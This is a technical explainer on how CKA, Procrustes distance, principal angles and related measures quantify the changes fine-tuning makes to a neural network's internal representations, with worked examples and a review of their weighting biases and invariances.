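# Measuring how fine-tuning changes a neural network: CKA, principal angles, Fisher distance and Jacobian alignment

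## What can change inside a network when it is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned something general, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Researchers compare the network before this training (the base model) with the network after it (the fine-tuned model) to find out which layers changed to handle the new task, or whether the network kept an old ability. For that they need a measure of how much has changed, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty for the inner layers alone. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), principal angles, Fisher distance and Jacobian alignment each measure a different kind of change, so one can show a large change while another shows very little for the same pair of models.

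### From activations to output probabilities

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers (the weights), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the transformer, the standard design, every token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its result to it. After the last layer, a final set of weights, the output head, converts the activations into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities for the next token.

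Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) writes the adapted layer as $W_0 + BA$, where $W_0$ is the original $m \times n$ weight matrix, $B$ is $m \times r$, $A$ is $r \times n$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $m$ or $n$. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method reduces the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A LoRA update can shift the output of its own matrix in at most $r$ directions, but later layers are nonlinear and can spread the effect over many more.

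### The representation matrix

To compare two versions of a network, a researcher runs the same fixed set of inputs, called the probe set, through both. At a chosen layer, each input produces a list of $d$ activations. Stacking the lists for $n$ inputs gives a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, called the representation and written $X$ for the base model and $Y$ for the fine-tuned model. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds the values of one coordinate, or "neuron", across all the inputs. One can picture the matrix as a cloud of $n$ points in a space with $d$ axes.

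*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) uses a typical set-up. Billa fed 290 probe texts to each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations at seven depths, from a tenth of the way up the network to the last layer. At each depth, Billa averaged the activations over the tokens of each text, which gave one row per text.

The result of any comparison depends on the probe set. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree closely because the probe inputs were easy, yet disagree on inputs unlike those in the training data.

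### Four kinds of change

Fine-tuning can move the points of the cloud relative to one another. For example, fine-tuning on film reviews might draw the favourable ones together and push the hostile ones away. CKA measures this change by comparing the pairwise similarities among inputs in $X$ with those in $Y$, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

A few directions, the leading principal components, tend to carry much of the variance in the activations, and fine-tuning can rotate them. Principal-angle drift is the set of angles between the subspace spanned by the top $k$ components before fine-tuning and the corresponding subspace afterward.

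Fine-tuning can also change the network's output probabilities. Fisher distance compares the probabilities from the original and fine-tuned networks on the same input, then averages the result over the probe set. It does not measure how either network computed those probabilities.

The last kind of change is in how a network responds to small changes around a given input. For example, the functions $f = x_1 + x_2$ and $g = 2x_1$ give the same answer whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so a probe set made only of such points would show no difference in output. But changing $x_2$ alone changes $f$ and not $g$. The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives that records such responses, from any chosen point in a network to any later point. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two versions' Jacobians at the same input. For $f$ and $g$ it is about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical directions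 of response.

These changes are loosely linked. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, either their representations differ at some layer or the last layer accounts for the whole difference. However, two models can give matching outputs from quite different representations. The distinction between outputs and representations is easy to lose in practice, because a common way to study a middle layer is to pass its activations straight through the output head and look at the resulting predictions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this technique and describes the result as output-mediated. The result measures how easily one can recover the task's answer from the layer, not how far the layer's geometry has moved, so the study also computes CKA.

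### Changing the activations and keeping the output

Some changes to a representation only change the coordinates used to describe it. A rotation turns the cloud of points about the origin and preserves every distance and angle. As is usual in this literature, the term here includes reflections. Scaling multiplies all the activations by the same positive number. An invertible linear map is any linear change of coordinates that can be undone, including rotations, scalings, uneven stretches and shears. A reparameterisation applies such a change to a layer and alters the later weights to cancel it, so the network's outputs stay the same.

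A layer with two coordinates shows how activations can change while the network still computes the same function from inputs to outputs. Let three inputs have the activations A = (3, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (3, 4), and let the output be twice the first coordinate plus the second. The outputs are 7, 4 and 10. Rotating the space by 90 degrees sends each point $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, so the activations become (−1, 3), (−2, 1) and (−4, 3). If the output weights are rotated in the same way, from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the outputs are still 7, 4 and 10. But each input's new activation vector is at right angles to its old one, so comparing them coordinate by coordinate gives a cosine similarity of zero.

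An uneven stretch can change even the arrangement of inputs relative to one another without affecting what the network computes. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of the original three points by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. The outputs stay the same, but A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. Before the stretch, B was 2.2 away from A and C was 3 away. Afterwards, B is 20 away.

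*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) writes the rotation case for two linear layers as $W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x$, where $O$ rotates the first layer's output and $O^{-1}$ rotates it back. The same method works on a transformer's residual stream, despite the transformer's nonlinear parts, and *SliceGPT* (2024) uses it to compress language models. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that every matrix that writes into the stream, starting with the token embeddings, is multiplied by the rotation $Q$, and every matrix that reads from the stream is multiplied by $Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation. Before each reading matrix, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the activations by a quantity that depends only on their overall length. A rotation preserves length, so the result is the same whether it is applied before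 or after this step. The nonlinear functions inside the layers are unaffected because the reading matrix cancels the rotation before they act and the writing matrix restores it afterwards, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Rotating a hidden layer leaves the model's output unchanged only under certain conditions. Many models multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain after normalising, and one must first merge those gains into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, subtracts the average over coordinates, which singles out one direction in the space, so one must rewrite it as RMSNorm before an arbitrary rotation will work. An uneven stretch changes lengths, so the network needs an explicit step to undo it before the normalisation. Picozzi (2026) stresses in *The information geometry of large language models is shared,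 learned, and controllable* that, with such compensation downstream, any invertible linear map of a hidden layer leaves every next-token distribution unchanged.

### Invariance

A measure is invariant to a kind of transformation if its value stays the same when $X$ and $Y$ each undergo a transformation of that kind, even if the two transformations differ. CKA is invariant to rotation, scaling and translation (adding the same vector to every row), but not to invertible linear maps in general. In the example above, it would detect the stretch but not the 90-degree turn. Fisher distance depends only on outputs, so no reparameterisation affects it.

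Invariance to rotation is useful when the coordinates are arbitrary. Without it, a measure would report a large change in the rotated network even though only the labelling had changed. But an invariant measure returns the same value whether or not the rotation took place, so it cannot be used to study the rotation itself. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested whether image networks trained from different random starts settle on the same axes. It found that they do to some extent, because the networks matched better along their own axes than along rotated ones, a difference that no rotation-invariant measure could have detected.

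A similarity measure can also be invariant to too many transformations. Some researchers have argued that it should ignore every invertible linear map, because a following linear layer could undo it. Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that when a layer has more coordinates than there are probe inputs, some invertible map carries almost any cloud of points onto almost any other, so nearly all representations count as equal under the measure. Layers this wide are common. For example, BERT-base, one of the models in Billa's study, has 768 coordinates per layer, and the study used 290 probe inputs.

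Procrustes distance takes the middle course and discards rotation only. It looks for the rotation that brings one cloud as close as possible to the other and reports what is left:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives the best $Q$ directly. The distance is zero for the turned network and positive for the stretched one. Billa first subtracts the column means and scales both matrices to unit size, so the distance runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to $\sqrt{2}$ (essentially uncorrelated).

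### Two versions of one model share coordinates

Much of the case for ignoring rotation comes from comparisons of separately trained networks. Coordinate 17 of one such network has no special relation to coordinate 17 of another, and *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) calls a direct comparison ill-defined until both are in a common coordinate system. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two image models of the same architecture and width, pre-trained on different collections of pictures. CKA between corresponding layers was high, but the cosine similarity of the raw activations was extremely low. After a Procrustes rotation estimated from 100 samples, the cosine similarity rose substantially.

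Even here the axes are not wholly arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one language model to the best-correlated coordinate of another and tested the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, falling to 0.25 when they rotated one model's axes at random. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in all twelve pairs of models and grew during training. The usual explanation, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats, is that the Adam optimiser computes its updates coordinate by coordinate and so favours the existing axes.

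Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so before the first training step, coordinate 17 is the same coordinate in both models. Training is unlikely to disturb this correspondence, because a rotation that leaves the outputs unchanged also leaves the training loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Son and colleagues found that, in their setting, activations stayed close to the pre-trained ones throughout fine-tuning.

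Steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, provide more practical evidence. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained such vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and transferred them between related models. Three base models given vectors from an instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned sibling gained 28% to 74% as much as they did from their own vectors. If fine-tuning had scrambled the coordinates, a vector from a sibling would have pointed in an arbitrary direction and should not have helped.

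So one can subtract $X$ from $Y$ entry by entry and expect the result to be meaningful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did nearly that with 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The study ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions. The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with access to them identified the broad objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better.

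CKA would have removed this signal because it first subtracts each column's mean, not because it is invariant to rotation. An average difference is a translation, the part of the change that all inputs share. Subtracting the mean from representations taken at those token positions therefore removes exactly the vector that revealed the subject.

A fine-tuned network starts with the same coordinates as the original, but long training can weaken that correspondence. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image network on twenty tasks in succession, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the raw activations for a fixed set of first-task images drifted further with every task. The arrangement of those images relative to one another, as measured by CKA, was much more stable.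 Twenty rounds of full training is more extensive than most fine-tuning, but the result shows that shared coordinates can't simply be assumed.

A simple check is to compute both the raw distance $\lVert X - Y \rVert_F$ and the Procrustes distance, with the same centring and scaling. The raw distance is never smaller, because the Procrustes distance is the minimum over all rotations of $Y$, including the one that leaves it unchanged. The gap between them is the part of the change that a rotation can account for. With few probe inputs, the gap overstates the role of rotation, because the many spare dimensions make a good fit easier to find.

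### When a measure is a distance

A mathematical distance satisfies three conditions. It is zero only between things that are equal, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Two representations count as equal if they differ only by transformations that the measure ignores, so a Procrustes distance of zero means that two representations match after a rotation.

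Many popular scores fail at least one condition for a distance metric. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, note that the fit of a linear regression between two representations depends on which one is the predictor. KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, is also asymmetric. CKA is symmetric, but the dissimilarity 1 − CKA violates the triangle inequality. Suppose a layer of the base model varies across the probe inputs in one pattern, the same layer of the fine-tuned model varies in an unrelated pattern, and a checkpoint saved halfway through training has both patterns in equal strength. CKA is 0.71 between the checkpoint and either model, and 0 between the two models. The dissimilarity is then 0.29 for each half of training and 1 for the whole, so adding up the changes between checkpoints gives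 0.58, well below the change from start to finish.

Williams and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance satisfies all three conditions. CKA also satisfies them if we take its arccosine, which converts the score to an angle. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses this version, called angular CKA, to measure the distance between successive layers of a network. In the example, each half of the journey is 45 degrees and the whole is 90.

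## Comparing the arrangement of inputs with CKA

CKA is high when the pairs of probe inputs that the base model represents most similarly are also the pairs that the fine-tuned model represents most similarly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) brought CKA from earlier work on kernel methods into the study of neural networks, where it is now one of the most common similarity measures.

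### Computing the score

The calculation starts by centring both representations, which means subtracting from each column of $X$ and $Y$ its mean over the probe set. Next come the similarity matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. An entry of $K$ is the dot product of the base model's centred activations for two inputs. It is positive when the two inputs lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The last step treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

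$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert_F \, \lVert L \rVert_F}$$

Here $\langle K, L \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

After centring, and multiplying by three to clear the fractions, the three inputs from the earlier example, A = (3, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (3, 4), become (2, −4), (−4, −1) and (2, 5). The dot products are −4 for A and B, −16 for A and C, and −13 for B and C, and the dot products of A, B and C with themselves are 20, 17 and 29. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 10 left the network's outputs unchanged, but it changes the dot products of the three pairs to −796, 380 and −805. A and C were the least similar pair and are now the most similar, and CKA between the original and stretched versions is 0.53. The 90-degree turn also left the outputs unchanged, but it preserves every dot product, so CKA is exactly 1.

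With many inputs the $n \times n$ matrices become large, but there is a way around them. Because $K$ and $L$ are symmetric, the sum of products of their entries equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $KL$. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so

$$\langle K, L \rangle = \operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y) = \lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2$$

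The same step turns $\lVert K \rVert_F$ into $\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F$, which gives the usual formula for linear CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Apart from a constant factor, $X^\top Y$ contains the covariance of every coordinate in the base model with every coordinate in the fine-tuned model. With 10,000 inputs and 768 coordinates, this version needs matrices of 768 by 768 instead of 10,000 by 10,000.

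The invariances follow from the formulas. Rotating $X$ by $Q$ gives $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so $K$ does not change. Scaling $X$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, and centring removes any translation.

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA for networks without shared coordinates. In their main test, they trained ten image networks of the same design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for any variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares representations up to any invertible linear map. On transformers the gap closed, and all the measures did reasonably well. Someone comparing a base model with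 its fine-tuned version already knows which layers correspond, so success at matching layers is little evidence of how well CKA measures the size of a change.

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different similarity function, or kernel. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, in which similarity falls with distance at an adjustable rate. In the layer-matching test, it scored between 80.6% and 99.3% depending on that rate and never beat the linear version. Most later work uses linear CKA.

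### The score as an angle

Angular CKA is the arccosine of the CKA score. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* explains that each similarity matrix, once centred and divided by its length, is a point on a sphere, and that angular CKA is the length of the shortest arc between two such points. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality. Two matrices of dot products never have a negative inner product, so the angle always lies between 0 and 90 degrees.

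Converting CKA to an angle is most useful near the top of the scale, where a fine-tuned model may well sit, because small departures from 1 are easier to see in degrees. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to 8.1 degrees, and 0.999 corresponds to 2.6 degrees. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how far small differences early in training push networks apart, reports the angle simply because it increases as representations become less alike, as the study's other measures do.

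*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) considers the simple case of a layer that varies across the inputs in only one pattern. If that pattern turns by an angle $\theta$, CKA is $\cos^2\theta$, the squared correlation between the old and new patterns. A correlation of 0.9 gives a CKA of 0.81, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25.

### How much each principal component counts

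Real layers vary in many patterns at once, and CKA does not weight them equally. A principal component has two parts: a direction in the space of activations, and a list of scores that says where each input falls along that direction. Write $u_i$ for the list of scores of the $i$-th component of $X$, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ for its variance (strictly, a number proportional to it). Write $w_j$ and $\kappa_j$ for the same quantities in $Y$. Then $K = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i u_i^\top$, $L = \sum_j \kappa_j w_j w_j^\top$, and CKA becomes

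$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \kappa_j \, (u_i^\top w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j \kappa_j^2}}$$

This formula contains the patterns over inputs but not the directions in activation space, so rotating the activations doesn't change CKA. A component that is the same in both models adds $\lambda_i^2$ to the numerator, so it is weighted by its squared variance.

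Suppose a layer has three components with variances 100, 10 and 1. Deleting the two smaller ones removes about a tenth of the total variance and two of the three things the layer encodes. CKA between the original and reduced layers is $\frac{100 \times 100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2 + 1^2} \times 100}$, or about 0.995. Deleting only the largest component gives about 0.10. If fine-tuning kept the largest component but replaced both smaller ones with unrelated patterns of the same size, CKA would be about 0.99.

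High-variance components dominate Procrustes distance less than they dominate CKA, because Procrustes distance weights an unchanged component by its variance, while CKA weights it by the square of its variance. When both matrices are scaled to unit Frobenius norm, the first deletion lowers the cosine used to compute Procrustes distance to 0.95, while CKA stays at 0.995. That cosine corresponds to a distance of 0.32, out of a maximum of 1.41.

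Kornblith and colleagues gave large components more weight partly because networks trained from different random starts tend to develop similar large components. In the linear case, gradient descent also learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the size of a direction affects training even if a later layer could in principle rescale it.

This weighting can make CKA depend mostly on one component. When Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, deleted only the leading component from a representation, CKA with the original fell to 0.27. By the formula above, that component held about 93% of the total squared variance.

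Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, found a similar concentration in Meta's LLaMA-2 chat models. They computed CKA between each layer and its neighbours, and measured how well the top one, three or ten components matched between the same layers. The top component hardly changed from layer to layer. The match for the top three rose and fell with CKA, with a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. The match for the top ten no longer resembled the CKA curve.

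These large components still affected the model's output, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the top one at a layer where CKA had shown a sharp change, the smaller LLaMA-2 model stopped using its usual answer format on multiple-choice questions. Removing the top three made it write a rationale for every option. Removing the rest of the top ten mostly changed the phrasing.

### High CKA after a real loss

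Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured what the weighting can hide. They deleted the principal components of BERT-base's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. Their threshold for whether a measure had detected the deletions was the average dissimilarity between networks that differed only in their random initialization.

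| Measure | Components deleted before the measure passed the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA did not detect the deletion until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Projection-weighted CCA detected it earlier, but by that measure the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA separated layers much better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two measures on both tests. Ding and colleagues then scored the measures against several kinds of behaviour.

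Their threshold is lenient for fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will usually differ less than two models trained from scratch, so CKA would detect a deletion sooner with a threshold based on that smaller difference. But changing the threshold doesn't change how CKA weights components, and a fine-tuned model that lost the same small components would still have a CKA close to 1.

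CKA can also be high between networks that have learned very different things. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared three image networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one untrained. Their early layers had high CKA with one another, although their filters looked drastically different and their features were not equally useful when tested with linear probes.

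### Low CKA without a change in behaviour

The same weighting can produce a low score when little of importance has happened. Suppose we split the probe inputs into two groups and push one group away from the other by a distance $c$, leaving everything inside each group as it was. As $c$ grows, the gap between the groups becomes the largest component and swamps the rest. Davari and colleagues proved what CKA with the original representation tends towards:

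$$\lim_{c \to \infty} \text{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \mu_S \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs that are not pushed, $\mu_S$ is the mean of their centred activations, and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the average squared length over all inputs. $D$ is the participation ratio $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which estimates how many directions the variance is spread over. For variances of 100, 10 and 1, $D$ is 1.2, and it would be 3 if all three were equal. The direction of the push does not appear in the formula, so a push along a direction that no later layer uses lowers CKA just as much as one that changes every output.

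Davari and colleagues tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved one class at a time in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. The CKA between the original and altered activations soon fell towards zero, yet a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image had the same effect, but they had to move much further.

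In a second experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained the network itself to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers, while another term in the training objective kept its outputs close to the original ones. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all pairs of layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the grid of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot, at similar accuracy. In the network with raised similarities, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, much as in their theorem, although the training objective didn't specify this.

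These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say that they may never occur in many applications. Ordinary fine-tuning does not optimize for CKA, but it could still move one group of inputs a long way, for instance if the model learns to treat requests in one language or on one topic differently. A low CKA would then mostly reflect that shift. An easy way to check for this is to plot the inputs on the first two principal components of each model's representations.

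A more recent result shows that equivalent networks can have a CKA near zero without any outliers. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider a layer that computes two features whose values over the inputs are uncorrelated and equal in size. Network A contains $M$ copies of the first feature and one of the second. It divides the first feature's outgoing weight equally among the copies, so the next layer receives exactly what a single copy would have sent. Network B has one copy of the first feature and $M$ of the second. Both networks compute the same function, and each layer is an invertible linear map of the other. But copying a feature $M$ times multiplies its variance by $M$, so the components have variances $M$ and 1 in A, and 1 and $M$ in B. Putting these into the formula gives

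$$\text{CKA} = \frac{M \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot M}{\sqrt{M^2+1}\,\sqrt{1+M^2}} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

The score is 1 with one copy of each, 0.6 with three and 0.2 with ten, and it tends to zero as $M$ grows.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to copy neurons, but it can strengthen one feature and weaken another while later weights compensate, which reweights the components in the same way as copying. Yamins and Nayebi correct CKA by counting each distinct feature once, whatever its size or number of copies, and prove that the corrected CKA equals 1 for equivalent networks of this kind. This correction requires knowing which coordinates carry which feature. According to their theory, such distinguished coordinates exist inside a transformer's attention and feed-forward parts but not in its residual stream, and studies of language models often take their representations from the residual stream.

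### Too few inputs for the width of the layer

Another problem is that the ordinary formula gives high scores even to unrelated data when there are few inputs and many coordinates. The diagonal entries of the similarity matrices, which compare each input with itself, cause this. They are always positive, and in a wide layer of random activations they are also far larger than the entries for pairs of different inputs, so $K$ and $L$ both resemble the identity matrix and therefore each other.

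Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the size of the effect. If two independent random matrices each have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, it reduces to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

Pure noise would have a CKA of about 0.73 with 290 inputs and 768 coordinates, as in Billa's study of BERT-base, and 0.07 with 10,000 inputs. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so they behave like a narrower layer and their scores are inflated less, but it is hard to predict how much less.

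Murphy and colleagues showed that the problem can distort the results of a real study. They compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. They then shuffled the brain data so that the recordings no longer matched the pictures. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography, CKA was the same before and after shuffling, so none of the apparent similarity came from what the people saw. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same problem in language models, where adding random noise to a representation raised its ordinary CKA with another.

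The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the standard estimator. Compute the similarity matrices without centring, set their diagonals to zero, and call the results $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. Then, with $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones,

$$H(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left[ \operatorname{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}}{n-2} + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} \right]$$

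The second and third terms do the centring. Debiased CKA is $H(K, L) / \sqrt{H(K, K)\,H(L, L)}$. It can range from −1 to 1 and scatters around zero for unrelated data, so slightly negative values are normal. It is still biased because it is a ratio of estimates, but Chun and colleagues found this bias to be minor.

An inflated ordinary score differs noticeably from the debiased score and falls as one adds inputs to the probe set. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ is another check. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) did this with 25,000 images and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates, and the debiased score for shuffled pairs never rose above 0.00054. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, inflation pushes the score towards 1 and makes the change look smaller than it was.

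Debiasing corrects for having few inputs but not for having few coordinates. Chun and colleagues show that the debiased score is too low when researchers record only some of a layer's neurons, as they must in brain recordings. The error is largest when the variance is spread over many directions. Anyone with access to the model can avoid this by using every coordinate of the layer. Debiasing also doesn't change the weighting by variance, so the deleted components in the 100, 10 and 1 example would be just as hard to detect.

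### What CKA says about linear readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets CKA in terms of what can be read from a layer. Suppose $z$ is a list of target values, one per input, such as 1 for each favourable film review and −1 for each hostile one. A linear readout is a set of weights $w$ on the layer's coordinates, and its predictions are $Xw$. The best weights maximise $z^\top X w - \tfrac{b}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, which rewards predictions that line up with the target and penalises large weights, with $b$ setting the strength of the penalty. The solution is $w = X^\top z / b$, so the predictions are $XX^\top z / b$, or $Kz/b$. For the same target, the best readout from the fine-tuned model predicts $Lz/b$.

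The agreement between the two sets of predictions is their dot product, $z^\top K L z / b^2$. Averaging it over many tasks with random target values, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs, gives $\operatorname{tr}(KL)/b^2$. This is the numerator of CKA apart from the constant $1/b^2$. Dividing by the geometric mean of each model's average agreement with itself gives CKA exactly. A high score therefore means that the best readouts from the two models make similar predictions over a broad range of tasks.

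This defence is substantial. A network's next layer begins by taking linear combinations of the activations, so what a linear readout can extract is somewhat relevant to what the network can use. Kornblith and colleagues also give an example where CKA tracked something useful. In a network they had made far too deep, more than half of the layers had high CKA with the last one, and classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through it.

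Large components dominate CKA because of the penalty on weights. Reading a low-variance direction takes large weights, so a readout that must keep its weights small barely uses it. Harvey and colleagues show that penalising the size of the predictions instead leads, by the same derivation, to CCA, which counts every direction equally. Ridge regression includes both penalties and lies between CKA and CCA. CKA therefore measures the agreement of the "best" readouts only if "best" is defined with a penalty on the weights.

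CKA divides one average over tasks by others, so tasks that produce strong predictions contribute more than tasks that produce weak ones. In the example with variances 100, 10 and 1, suppose a task's target follows the smallest component exactly. The base model's readout predicts the target correctly but weakly, while the fine-tuned model's readout predicts zero after the deletion. The agreement on that task is therefore zero, even though CKA is 0.995. Harvey and colleagues also define best-case and worst-case versions, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac{1}{2}(KL + LK)$, but people report the average.

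CKA does not test whether two networks work in the same way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA and related measures concern what one can decode from a layer, and that their inventors never offered them as evidence of a shared mechanism.

A high CKA supports the claim that the overall arrangement of inputs survived fine-tuning, but not that a behaviour that depends on a low-variance direction did. The formula with principal components gives a rough limit on how large a change is compatible with a given score. If fine-tuning replaces a component with an unrelated pattern of the same size, CKA falls by that component's share of the total squared variance. CKA can therefore be 0.99 even if fine-tuning has completely replaced a component with a tenth of the variance of the largest one. A refusal to answer dangerous questions, or a fact learned in fine-tuning,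 could easily depend on a component with even less variance.

For a behaviour like this, it is better to test the relevant task directly, by labelling the probe inputs for that task, training a linear probe on each model's activations, and comparing the two probes' accuracies on held-out inputs. The probe should have only a light penalty, because a heavy one would again make it rely mainly on the largest components. In the BERT experiment, Ding and colleagues' film-review probe served as such a test, and its accuracy began to fall long before CKA changed.

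## Comparing the main directions of activity with principal angles

Fine-tuning can rotate the few directions that carry most of a layer's variance, and principal-angle drift measures how far they turn. It is computed from the directions alone, regardless of where each input falls along them. CKA compares those input positions and is unaffected by which way the directions point, so one measure can show a large change when the other shows little.

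### Computing the angles

As with CKA, the calculation starts by centring $X$ and $Y$. The singular value decomposition of $X$ gives its principal components, and the $k$ directions with the largest variance become the columns of a matrix $U$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. The same step on $Y$ gives $V$. All the columns have length 1, and those within each matrix are perpendicular to one another, so $U^\top V$ is a $k \times k$ table of cosines between the base model's directions and the fine-tuned model's. Its singular values $s_1 \geq \dots \geq s_k$ lie between 0 and 1, and they give the principal angles:

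$$\theta_i = \arccos s_i$$

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to the pairs already chosen, up to $\theta_k$, the largest. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90° means one subspace contains a direction perpendicular to everything in the other.

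Suppose a layer has three coordinates and $k = 2$. The base model's subspace is the plane of the first two axes. The fine-tuned model's subspace is the plane containing the first axis and a direction tilted 30° from the second axis towards the third. Then $U^\top V$ has 1 and 0.87 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 30°. Describing the tilted plane with a different pair of perpendicular directions would change the entries of $U^\top V$ but not its singular values.

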